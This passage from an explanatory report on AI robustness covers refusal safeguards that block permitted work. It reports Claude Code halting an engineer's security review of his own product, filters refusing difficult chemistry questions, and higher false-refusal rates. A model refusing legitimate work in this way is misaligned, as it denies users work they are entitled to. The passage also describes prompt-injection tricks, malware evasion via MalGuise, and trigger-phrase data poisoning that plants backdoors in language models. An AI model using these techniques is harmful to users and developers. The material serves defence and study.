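The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (three colours for each of 1,024 pixels). An attacker who spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over them can change each by about 0.021, or a little over 5 levels out of 255. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the same radius allows a change of less than one level to each. The noise needed for the guarantee is much larger. With σ = 0.5, it typically changes each value by half of the full brightness range. The developer has to train the model on noisy images so that it can recognise them, which lowers its clean accuracy. Raising σ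 widens the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers *p*.

Certification is slow because the operator has to estimate *p* from a sample. If the model gives the winning answer for 99.1% of 100,000 noisy copies, the operator can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 99.0%. At one millisecond per copy, this takes 100 seconds. Using only 100 copies weakens the guarantee. Even if they all agree, the lower bound at the same confidence is 93.3%, and the radius falls to 0.75.

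A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. A vote over 100 copies takes a tenth of a second, and enough parallel hardware can shorten the delay without changing the total computing. An operator could therefore use the quick vote for daily work and certify only a sample of inputs, or the most important ones. A hospital laboratory could wait 100 seconds for a certified prediction on a scan, but a car that processes 30 camera frames a second couldn't wait even a tenth of a second for each frame.

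The certificate guarantees that no change within the radius alters the model's answer, but it does not guarantee that the answer is correct. A rotated photograph or a rewritten program will usually lie far outside the radius, even if a person would say that nothing important has changed. Randomised smoothing is therefore most useful where the attacker can make only small numerical changes.

### Malware detectors that need monthly updates

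Malware authors don't have to keep their changes small. They also release new programs constantly, so even a detector that nobody attacks directly becomes less accurate with age. Li and colleagues studied both problems together in AdvDA, a detector designed for monthly retraining. It represents each program file as an image and learns from a fixed stock of older labelled files, plus 500 from the current month. Training also makes the detector's internal features similar for old and new files. Li and colleagues used Windows malware from March to May 2024 as the old stock, and tested each monthly update on the following month's malware, from August to December.

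They attacked the detector in two ways. The first was PGD on the image's pixels, with full access to the model. The second, MalGuise, changes the program itself and needs only the detector's score. It redirects function calls to a new section of the file, where added code runs instructions that do nothing, makes the original call and jumps back, so the program still works. A search looks for the combination of redirected calls that lowers the score most without growing the file by more than 5%.

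Five of the nine detectors show the pattern. All the figures are averages over the five monthly tests, and all except the hours are also averages over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Attacked files used in training | Success of PGD at 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Ordinary malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
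| PGD at 8/255, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The last row shows the study's largest accuracy loss, 32 to 44 percentage points depending on the permitted false positive rate. It occurred only when the developers replaced both the old and the new malware with versions that MalGuise had altered. Li and colleagues think the detector then learned from examples that resembled neither ordinary old malware nor the new kind. When the developers altered only the new files, detection of ordinary malware was almost unchanged.

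Multiplying the two detection columns gives a rough estimate of how much malware each version would catch if every malicious file arrived with MalGuise's alterations. The undefended detector would catch about 61 in 100 files (70.3% × 87.1%). Training on altered new files raises this to about 66, but training on altered old and new files lowers it to about 30, so the version with the lowest attack success rate would also catch the fewest altered malicious files. The estimate is rough because Li and colleagues measured attack success on files that all nine detectors had recognised before the attack.

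The main reason to reject the severe version is that it lowers detection. It takes 76.8 times as long as ordinary training, mostly because MalGuise has to attack all the old files, but 18 hours once a month is manageable for a security company. Training on altered new files takes about 45 minutes instead of 15, barely lowers accuracy and reduces MalGuise's success by more than half, so it is a usable defence against that particular attack.

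Training against MalGuise gives no protection against PGD, and PGD training gives no consistent protection against MalGuise. The detector in the second row let through only 3.2% of attacks in the matching PGD test at 2/255, but robustness at that strength mostly disappears at 8/255. A vendor therefore has to guess which attack will come, and training for the stronger PGD attack lowers ordinary detection by 10 to 16 points. MalGuise is probably the more realistic threat for most vendors, because PGD alters the image directly and a malware author would still have to turn those pixel changes into a program that runs.

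The choice of detector made more difference than the training. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, an older detector that reads a file's raw bytes, but only 13% against AdvDA without any defence. Li and colleagues suggest AdvDA's image network is insensitive to small local changes. They propose running a PGD-trained and a MalGuise-trained detector side by side and flagging a file if either gives an alarm, but they have not yet tested how this affects false alarms.

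### Teaching language models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train language models in much the same way, but the inner search must find text instead of pixel changes. For prompt injection, a second model usually writes the attacks. The developer places each attack in an email or web page that the assistant will read, rewards the attacking model when the assistant follows the injected instructions, and saves the successful injections as training data for the assistant.

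*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assistant must then learn something harder than refusal. It can decline a jailbreak outright, but here it has to ignore one part of a document while using the rest to finish the user's task.

He and colleagues tested the assumption that more successful attacks make better training data. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and the one from *PISmith* (2026), on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The gap between the two attackers was smaller against Llama-8B.

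They then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when the document contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and gets a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. Afterwards, He and colleagues attacked the retrained models on 40 new tasks with three attack methods not used in training, and recorded the result of the most damaging one.

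| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked of 40, RL-Hammer data | Tasks hijacked of 40, PISmith data | Ordinary tasks completed: before | After, RL-Hammer data | After, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 62% | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 62% | 49% | 54% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 40% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 40% | 15% | 16% |

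Training on the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported this as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only one comparison shows a difference of more than two tasks, and the 40 tasks were deliberately hard ones on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment also compares two tools, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer collects more attacks with the same tool.

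Still, the proposed explanation is plausible. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as stating that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that trick. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The assistant may then train on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

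He and colleagues checked this by sorting the injections by trick and having a language model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the known tricks explained a set of unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's score stopped rising early in the run. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward for new tricks that succeed, and its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

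The last three columns of the table matter just as much to users. Imitation training cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to about 15%. The trained model's low number of hijacked tasks is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because a model that rarely completes a task for its user may also fail to complete one for an attacker. Reinforcement learning also reduced the models' usefulness, but by less than imitation training in all four cases.

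PIPETTE shows that this loss is avoidable, at least for one small model. It trains the assistant to check whether each action serves the user's request, and corrects individual words in its output instead of grading the whole task at once. According to Zorz, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Standard injections almost never worked on it. Attackers who revised their text for about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested this way.

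Attackers can also train on more varied material. *PISmith* reports an attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. The attacking model hijacked it on 87% of first attempts, and on 99% after training on a wider range of tasks.

### Results at OpenAI

Large providers can do much more of this training than university groups. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, with as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red learns by playing against a varied group of defending models, and OpenAI uses its attacks to train the models it sells. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

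Instructions hidden in documents and web pages, known as indirect attacks, remain harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of direct tests and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the larger GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%.

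GPT-6 Sol is cheaper than Astra but less robust. OpenAI published test results for Sol on October 7 in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to the journalist 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. GPT-6 Luna, the model for free accounts, resisted 99.79% and 95.80%. Sol and Luna had the same types of training as Astra, so the method alone does not guarantee Astra's results, and a customer who chooses a cheaper model may also get a less robust one.

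These are averages per attempt. If attempts were independent, a 2.87% chance of success per attempt against GPT-6 Sol would give an attacker a 35% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. The test attacks also came from GPT-Red, which had helped train the models.

An outside test of Astra is more informative in this respect. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 injections from its public attack competitions, covering coding, computer use and other work with tools. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement, though the test was static. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has since superseded these figures for OpenAI's leading models.

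The same approach has made jailbreaks harder. OpenAI reports that, on a fixed set of prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 85.8%. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because attacking models had written the prompts specifically to break older OpenAI models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so GPT-6 Sol had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

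Some of this protection leaves users with more refusals and less helpful answers. In OpenAI's test with harmless biology questions, GPT-6 Sol wrongly refused 3.6%, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

In an earlier experiment, a model did worse on measures of preference after training, a loss that tests of knowledge or reasoning would miss. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to give the developer's instructions priority over conflicting ones from the user, and its score on such conflicts rose from 0.83 to 0.95. OpenAI lists the other results under the heading "No capability regressions". Scores in science and mathematics stayed about the same, but the model won a smaller share of chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model (0.66, down from 0.71), and a separate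 preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

For an organisation that buys access to a hosted model, this is the cheapest form of adversarial training, because the provider pays for the search and the retraining, and the customer has nothing to install or maintain. But the customer cannot control the balance between robustness and refusals, so a biology department that gets too many refusals has to negotiate special access or use another model.

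## Detectors, filters and their false alarms

A detector checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't change the model, so a company can add one to a model that somebody else trained and replace it without retraining the model. The main drawback is false alarms, which in practice usually outnumber correct ones by far more than one would expect from the detector's error rate.

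### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the input resembles the attacks it learned from. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for every input that scores above it. With invented figures, one detector might perform like this at three settings:

| Threshold | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless inputs flagged, of 10,000 | False positive rate |
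|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99 | 400 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 5 | 0.05% |

A detector's scores for attacks and harmless inputs overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. Moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. To catch 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.05%, the developer has to build a detector whose scores overlap less.

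### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 0.5% sounds low, but it applies to all the harmless inputs, and there may be very many of them. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends on the base rate, which is the share of inputs that are attacks. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked this out for systems that look for intruders on computer networks. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

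share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose an assistant receives a million inputs a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.5% raises an average of 9.5 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones a day, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. If the false positive rate falls to 0.05%, the detector raises about 500 false alarms a day, and about 1.9% of its alarms are real.

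Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the detector with the 0.5% false positive rate caught all 10 attacks, still only 0.2% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The same detector would do much better where attacks are common. If 100,000 of the million inputs were attacks, it would raise 95,000 real alarms and 4,500 false ones.

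Axelsson's example was a small office network that produced a million log entries a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in about ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when one went off. He had no experiments on security staff to rely on, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

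If staff spend two minutes on each false alarm, 5,000 a day take 167 hours, the work of about 21 people, while 500 take about 17 hours. If the detector blocks inputs automatically, the operator avoids this work, but 5,000 harmless requests fail every day.

### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

Many researchers hoped to avoid the difficulties of robust classification by building detectors for altered images. A model would not have to recognise an altered photograph of a cat as a cat, only detect the alteration and reject the image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detection avoids less of this difficulty than it appears to.

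His argument starts from a robust detector. It labels the original photograph correctly, and when the photograph is altered by a distance of up to ε, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. He uses this detector to build a classifier that never rejects an image and withstands alterations of up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has altered the cat photograph by at most ε/2.

1. The classifier runs the detector on the altered photograph. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses that label, which must be right.
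2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered photograph for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original photograph lies within that range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label. The classifier therefore outputs "cat". Engineers use the same reasoning for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

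Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2 can serve as a detector for alterations up to ε if it rejects every image within ε/2 of one it labels differently. Detection is therefore easier than robust classification, but only by a factor of two in distance.

Buyers and reviewers can use this to check a detector's advertised results. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RobustBench's collection of small photographs, implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier of the time that used no extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One implied 75% robust accuracy where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another supposedly caught alterations to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit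 and the nearest example of a different digit. Most of the 12 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke several completely.

The result doesn't rule out a fast detector, even if no fast classifier exists, because the classifier's search would take far too long to run. Tramèr doubts this will help much, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. The proof also requires a true distance metric, so it doesn't cover stickers and other patches as they are usually measured. And it concerns the worst alteration an attacker could find, so a detector might still stop most attacks people actually attempt.

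It is even less relevant to jailbreaks, because someone writing a jailbreak doesn't have to start from a harmless prompt and stay within a small distance of it. A text filter also has a different task from an image classifier, since it only has to recognise a forbidden subject. Someone has to build such a filter to find out whether it can be both strong and tolerable.

### Constitutional Classifiers

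Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on such a filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. They were concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where an untrained person would need reliable answers to many questions in a row.

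The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that names forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A language model not trained to refuse writes thousands of questions and answers on each subject, and software then translates, rephrases and disguises them. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes the threshold.

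They first built a prototype that favoured protection over everything else, and invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total and submitting 113 reports. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. No report had answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and none had more than five answers that matched an unprotected model's detail. A software error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm, made one report appear at first to have succeeded completely.

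The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues therefore redesigned it. They expanded the list of harmless subjects, produced more varied training data, and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also changed how they set the thresholds, choosing those that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, such as at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals in the longer conversations of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Training without the harmless subjects made the classifiers much weaker at the same false positive rate, probably because they could not distinguish ordinary chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

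In an automated test, the new version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. That increase represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points.

These results are good, but they come from a new version, not the system that people had spent thousands of hours attacking. The new version covered only chemical weapons, and its 95% figure comes from an automated test. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. This is much lower than 44%, but it still means about 17,400 wrong refusals per million conversations.

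### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most of the extra computing came from the prompt classifier, which had to process every input in full. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a second generation of classifiers that avoids most of this work.

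The older output classifier saw the answer without the question, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. An "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the answer together as the answer is generated, replaced the prompt classifier. This made successful attacks rarer but increased computation by half.

A cascade of two detectors can reduce the compute needed for screening. The first detector uses little compute and checks every exchange. It passes only suspicious exchanges to the second, which uses more compute and makes the final decision. Many false alarms from the first detector are acceptable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

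If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the saving from a cascade depends on how much compute the smaller classifier uses and how much traffic it passes on. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the smaller classifier used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The smaller classifier accounted for more than three quarters of this, so it was the part to improve.

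They replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses numbers the main model has already computed. A language model computes thousands of these internal numbers for every token it reads or writes, and the probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. For an open model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

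Two details of the design reduce false alarms. The probe's score is an average over recent tokens, so one odd word does not stop an answer. For exchanges that reach the compute-intensive classifier, the final score combines the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the classifier's (0.45). This works better than either detector alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The table shows computing relative to their own rebuild of the first-generation design. A serious break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

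| System | Computing, % of first generation | Serious breaks found | Attack attempts | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals, % of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation (separate checks of prompt and answer) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
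| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

If the first generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, then 3.5% of that is a little under 1%. This is an estimate, because the two papers used somewhat different classifiers and protected different models. Even so, the reduction is large enough to make a substantial expense negligible.

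The gain in protection is less certain. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the version with the probe, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious break, which took 30 hours, and no method that got the model to answer all eight questions. Four methods had done so against the first generation, after 27 hours on average. But one break is a very small number to base a rate on. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

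The skill of the attackers also matters. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. An operator should therefore expect this kind of filter to keep out most attackers and delay the most skilled. Some who get past it also get worse answers, because disguising a request can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised ordinary science questions in two ways, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other.

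### Why the refusal figures differ

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first generation, but their own comparison puts the first generation at 0.073%. The two first-generation figures could both be correct because they measure different things.

Sharma and colleagues sampled 5,000 conversations and counted only the additional refusals, with thresholds that allowed several false alarms per thousand. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design, set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and measured the share of queries it refused in real traffic. One conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per query will usually be lower than a rate per conversation. The subjects covered, the models and the dates also differed.

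The fairest comparison is therefore between 0.073% and 0.050%, a reduction of about a third. The two systems in between refused even less often. The second generation's main achievement was to reduce computing without bringing back the earlier refusals.

None of these percentages is a false positive rate either. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries, and an unknown number of those were real attempts to get forbidden information. The false positive rate would be roughly 0.05% at most, if every refusal were a mistake. This figure comes from a month-long trial in which the detector recorded what it would have blocked but let everything through. Any operator can run such a trial before switching on a filter, without its mistakes affecting users.

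A smaller company can copy some of this design. It can train a probe on an open-weight model but not on one it rents through an ordinary API, because training a probe requires access to the model's internal activations. With either kind of model, it can place a small classifier in front of a larger one. The rewards and months of testing are harder to copy, but Anthropic's customers benefit from them without paying separately.

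### When the cheap stage becomes the weak point

In any cascade, the second, more compute-intensive detector can catch only the attacks that the first one flags. If the first flags 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. An attacker who can reliably evade the first detector doesn't need to evade the second.

In September 2026, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues measured this effect in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Antivirus companies keep the structure of their products secret, so the team built its own system, Obelisk, with the three levels that such products appear to have. The first compares each file with lists of known malicious patterns and known harmless programs. The second uses a machine-learning model to estimate from the file's contents how likely it is to be malware. The third runs the file in an emulator, an imitation of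 a Windows computer, and uses a larger model to examine the file's behaviour.

Emulation takes about 8 seconds per file, so it matters most which files can skip it. In the standard version, the second level can only declare a file malicious or send it on to the emulator. Most harmless programs therefore pass through all three levels, and the average check takes at least 4 seconds. The faster versions use two thresholds. With the widest filter tested, the second level clears files with an estimated malware probability below 3.7%, flags those above 96.3% as malware, and sends only the rest to the emulator. This makes the average check roughly ten times as fast.

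On ordinary files, the wide filter detects about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, even in a version that took far less time to train than the standard one. Detection improves as fewer files reach the emulator, because the third-level model is less accurate than the second. A company that tested only speed and accuracy would choose the wide filter.

Ponte and colleagues then altered 700 malicious programs by adding harmless content that never runs. The standard version was the most robust in almost every test, and the versions trained on filtered data were the least robust. With the wide filter, a malware author only has to push the estimate below 3.7% to get past the whole system. The quick training reduced robustness further. The third level of that version learned from 3,373 files instead of 67,611 and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

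A narrower filter avoids much of this. When only files with an estimate below about 0.3% passed immediately, and the third level had learned from all the data, the system was about as robust as the standard version and still fast, but training took more than 100 hours. Ponte and colleagues recommend this version for companies with plenty of computing for training but little time per file, and the standard version where a delay of several seconds is acceptable. They recommend the wide filter only when computing is scarce for both training and checking files.

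The first level works better when its list of malicious patterns is secret. In the standard version, the list stopped about 75% of the altered programs when the attacker did not know it, and about 25% when he did. Antivirus products often store such lists on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract them. The real figures may be worse for the defender, because the team designed its attacks against the early levels and did not refine them against the complete system.

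Anthropic's cascade has the same structure, since about 94.5% of its traffic never reaches the more compute-intensive classifier. But its attackers are in a weaker position than malware authors because they cannot practise on a private copy. The probe runs on Anthropic's servers and uses the internal activations of a model that nobody outside the company can download.

The malware figures also need adjusting for the base rate, because nearly half of Obelisk's test files were malicious. On a network where one new file in 1,000 is malware, a detector that catches 96% with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one. Lists of known harmless programs reduce that number considerably, so they are one of the easiest parts of the system to justify.

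### Who gets the false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a few people. Sharma and colleagues tested their redesigned classifiers on chemistry conversations from WildChat and found that they blocked 3.4% that the model itself would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals for Claude.ai as a whole. The false positive rate was 1.5% on a set of school and university chemistry questions, but 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A research chemist may therefore be blocked every day, while someone asking for a recipe will probably never be. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

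Security requests are harder to filter than chemistry requests because a harmless one and a harmful one can be identical. An engineer who asks for the weak points of a program may own it or be planning to break into it, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a problem that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

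Anthropic offers exemptions through a verification programme. According to techtipsy, applicants must wait several working days, submit an identity document and give up any special limit on how long Anthropic keeps their data, and may still be turned down. He also objects that criminals can use models without safeguards. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that he finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and that his post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on one's own systems, but the automatic block can still stop it.

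Investigators have met the same obstacle. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, reported in August that safety filters had begun to hinder analysis of real attacks, after Claude refused to read the code of another AI agent. We can't tell from individual cases how often such blocks happen, but they show why an average over all users is a poor guide for a security team. Checking identities is a reasonable way to handle requests that can't be judged by their text alone, but it replaces a false alarm with paperwork and delay, and some customers will prefer to change models.

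Detectors can also harm little-known websites. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, studied language models that decide whether a web page is a phishing site, one that imitates a trusted brand to steal passwords. The owner of such a site can attack the model with prompt injection, such as hidden text that calls the page a university training exercise. In February 2026 they published a defence called InjectDefuser, which marks the page's content as untrusted, supplies a list of the genuine addresses of well-known brands, and checks that the model's answer has the right format.

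The test used 2,000 imitation login pages with hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to report phishing, including when it refused to answer. The test for false alarms used 250 legitimate websites from near the bottom of a ranking of the million most popular.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, simple prompt | Attacks that succeed, InjectDefuser | Honest sites flagged, simple prompt | Honest sites flagged, InjectDefuser |
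|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

With GPT-5, the defence almost eliminated the attacks and did not increase false alarms. With Gemma 3, a small open model, it flagged 63 of the 250 honest sites and still let through more than a third of the attacks. Whether the defence is usable can therefore depend on the model, and a company that chose Gemma 3 to save money would hurt small businesses whose customers could no longer reach them. A test with famous websites might not have revealed these failures, because the model has already learned their addresses.

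With GPT-5, the defence added about 3 seconds per page, bringing the total to nearly 15 seconds, and the additional text cost less than a tenth of a cent. That is acceptable for checking reported pages in the background, but too slow for a browser that has to decide before it opens each page. Even with the defence, 8.9% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on 25 real phishing pages to which the team had added hidden instructions. The team also tested only fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

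Even GPT-5's 1.2% false positive rate on honest sites is imprecise, because it represents only three sites out of 250. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.5%. A buyer who needs a rate below 0.05% could establish it with 95% confidence by testing about 6,000 harmless inputs without a single false alarm, provided that the inputs resemble the buyer's own traffic, including any from chemists, security engineers or obscure websites.

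## Keeping poisoned data out

A developer can defend against poisoning by checking the data before training a model on it. Someone can look through a few thousand examples. But a language model with 13 billion weights might learn from 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words, which would take one person about 6,500 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so developers could hope that a large dataset would dilute any poison. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

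### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could be enough to poison a language model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

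Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

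The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team poisoned the fine-tuning data so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

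These results don't mean that 250 web pages are enough to take over a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers, and more complex behaviour may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

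Defenders also have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against evasion. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model.

### Removing examples that harm accuracy

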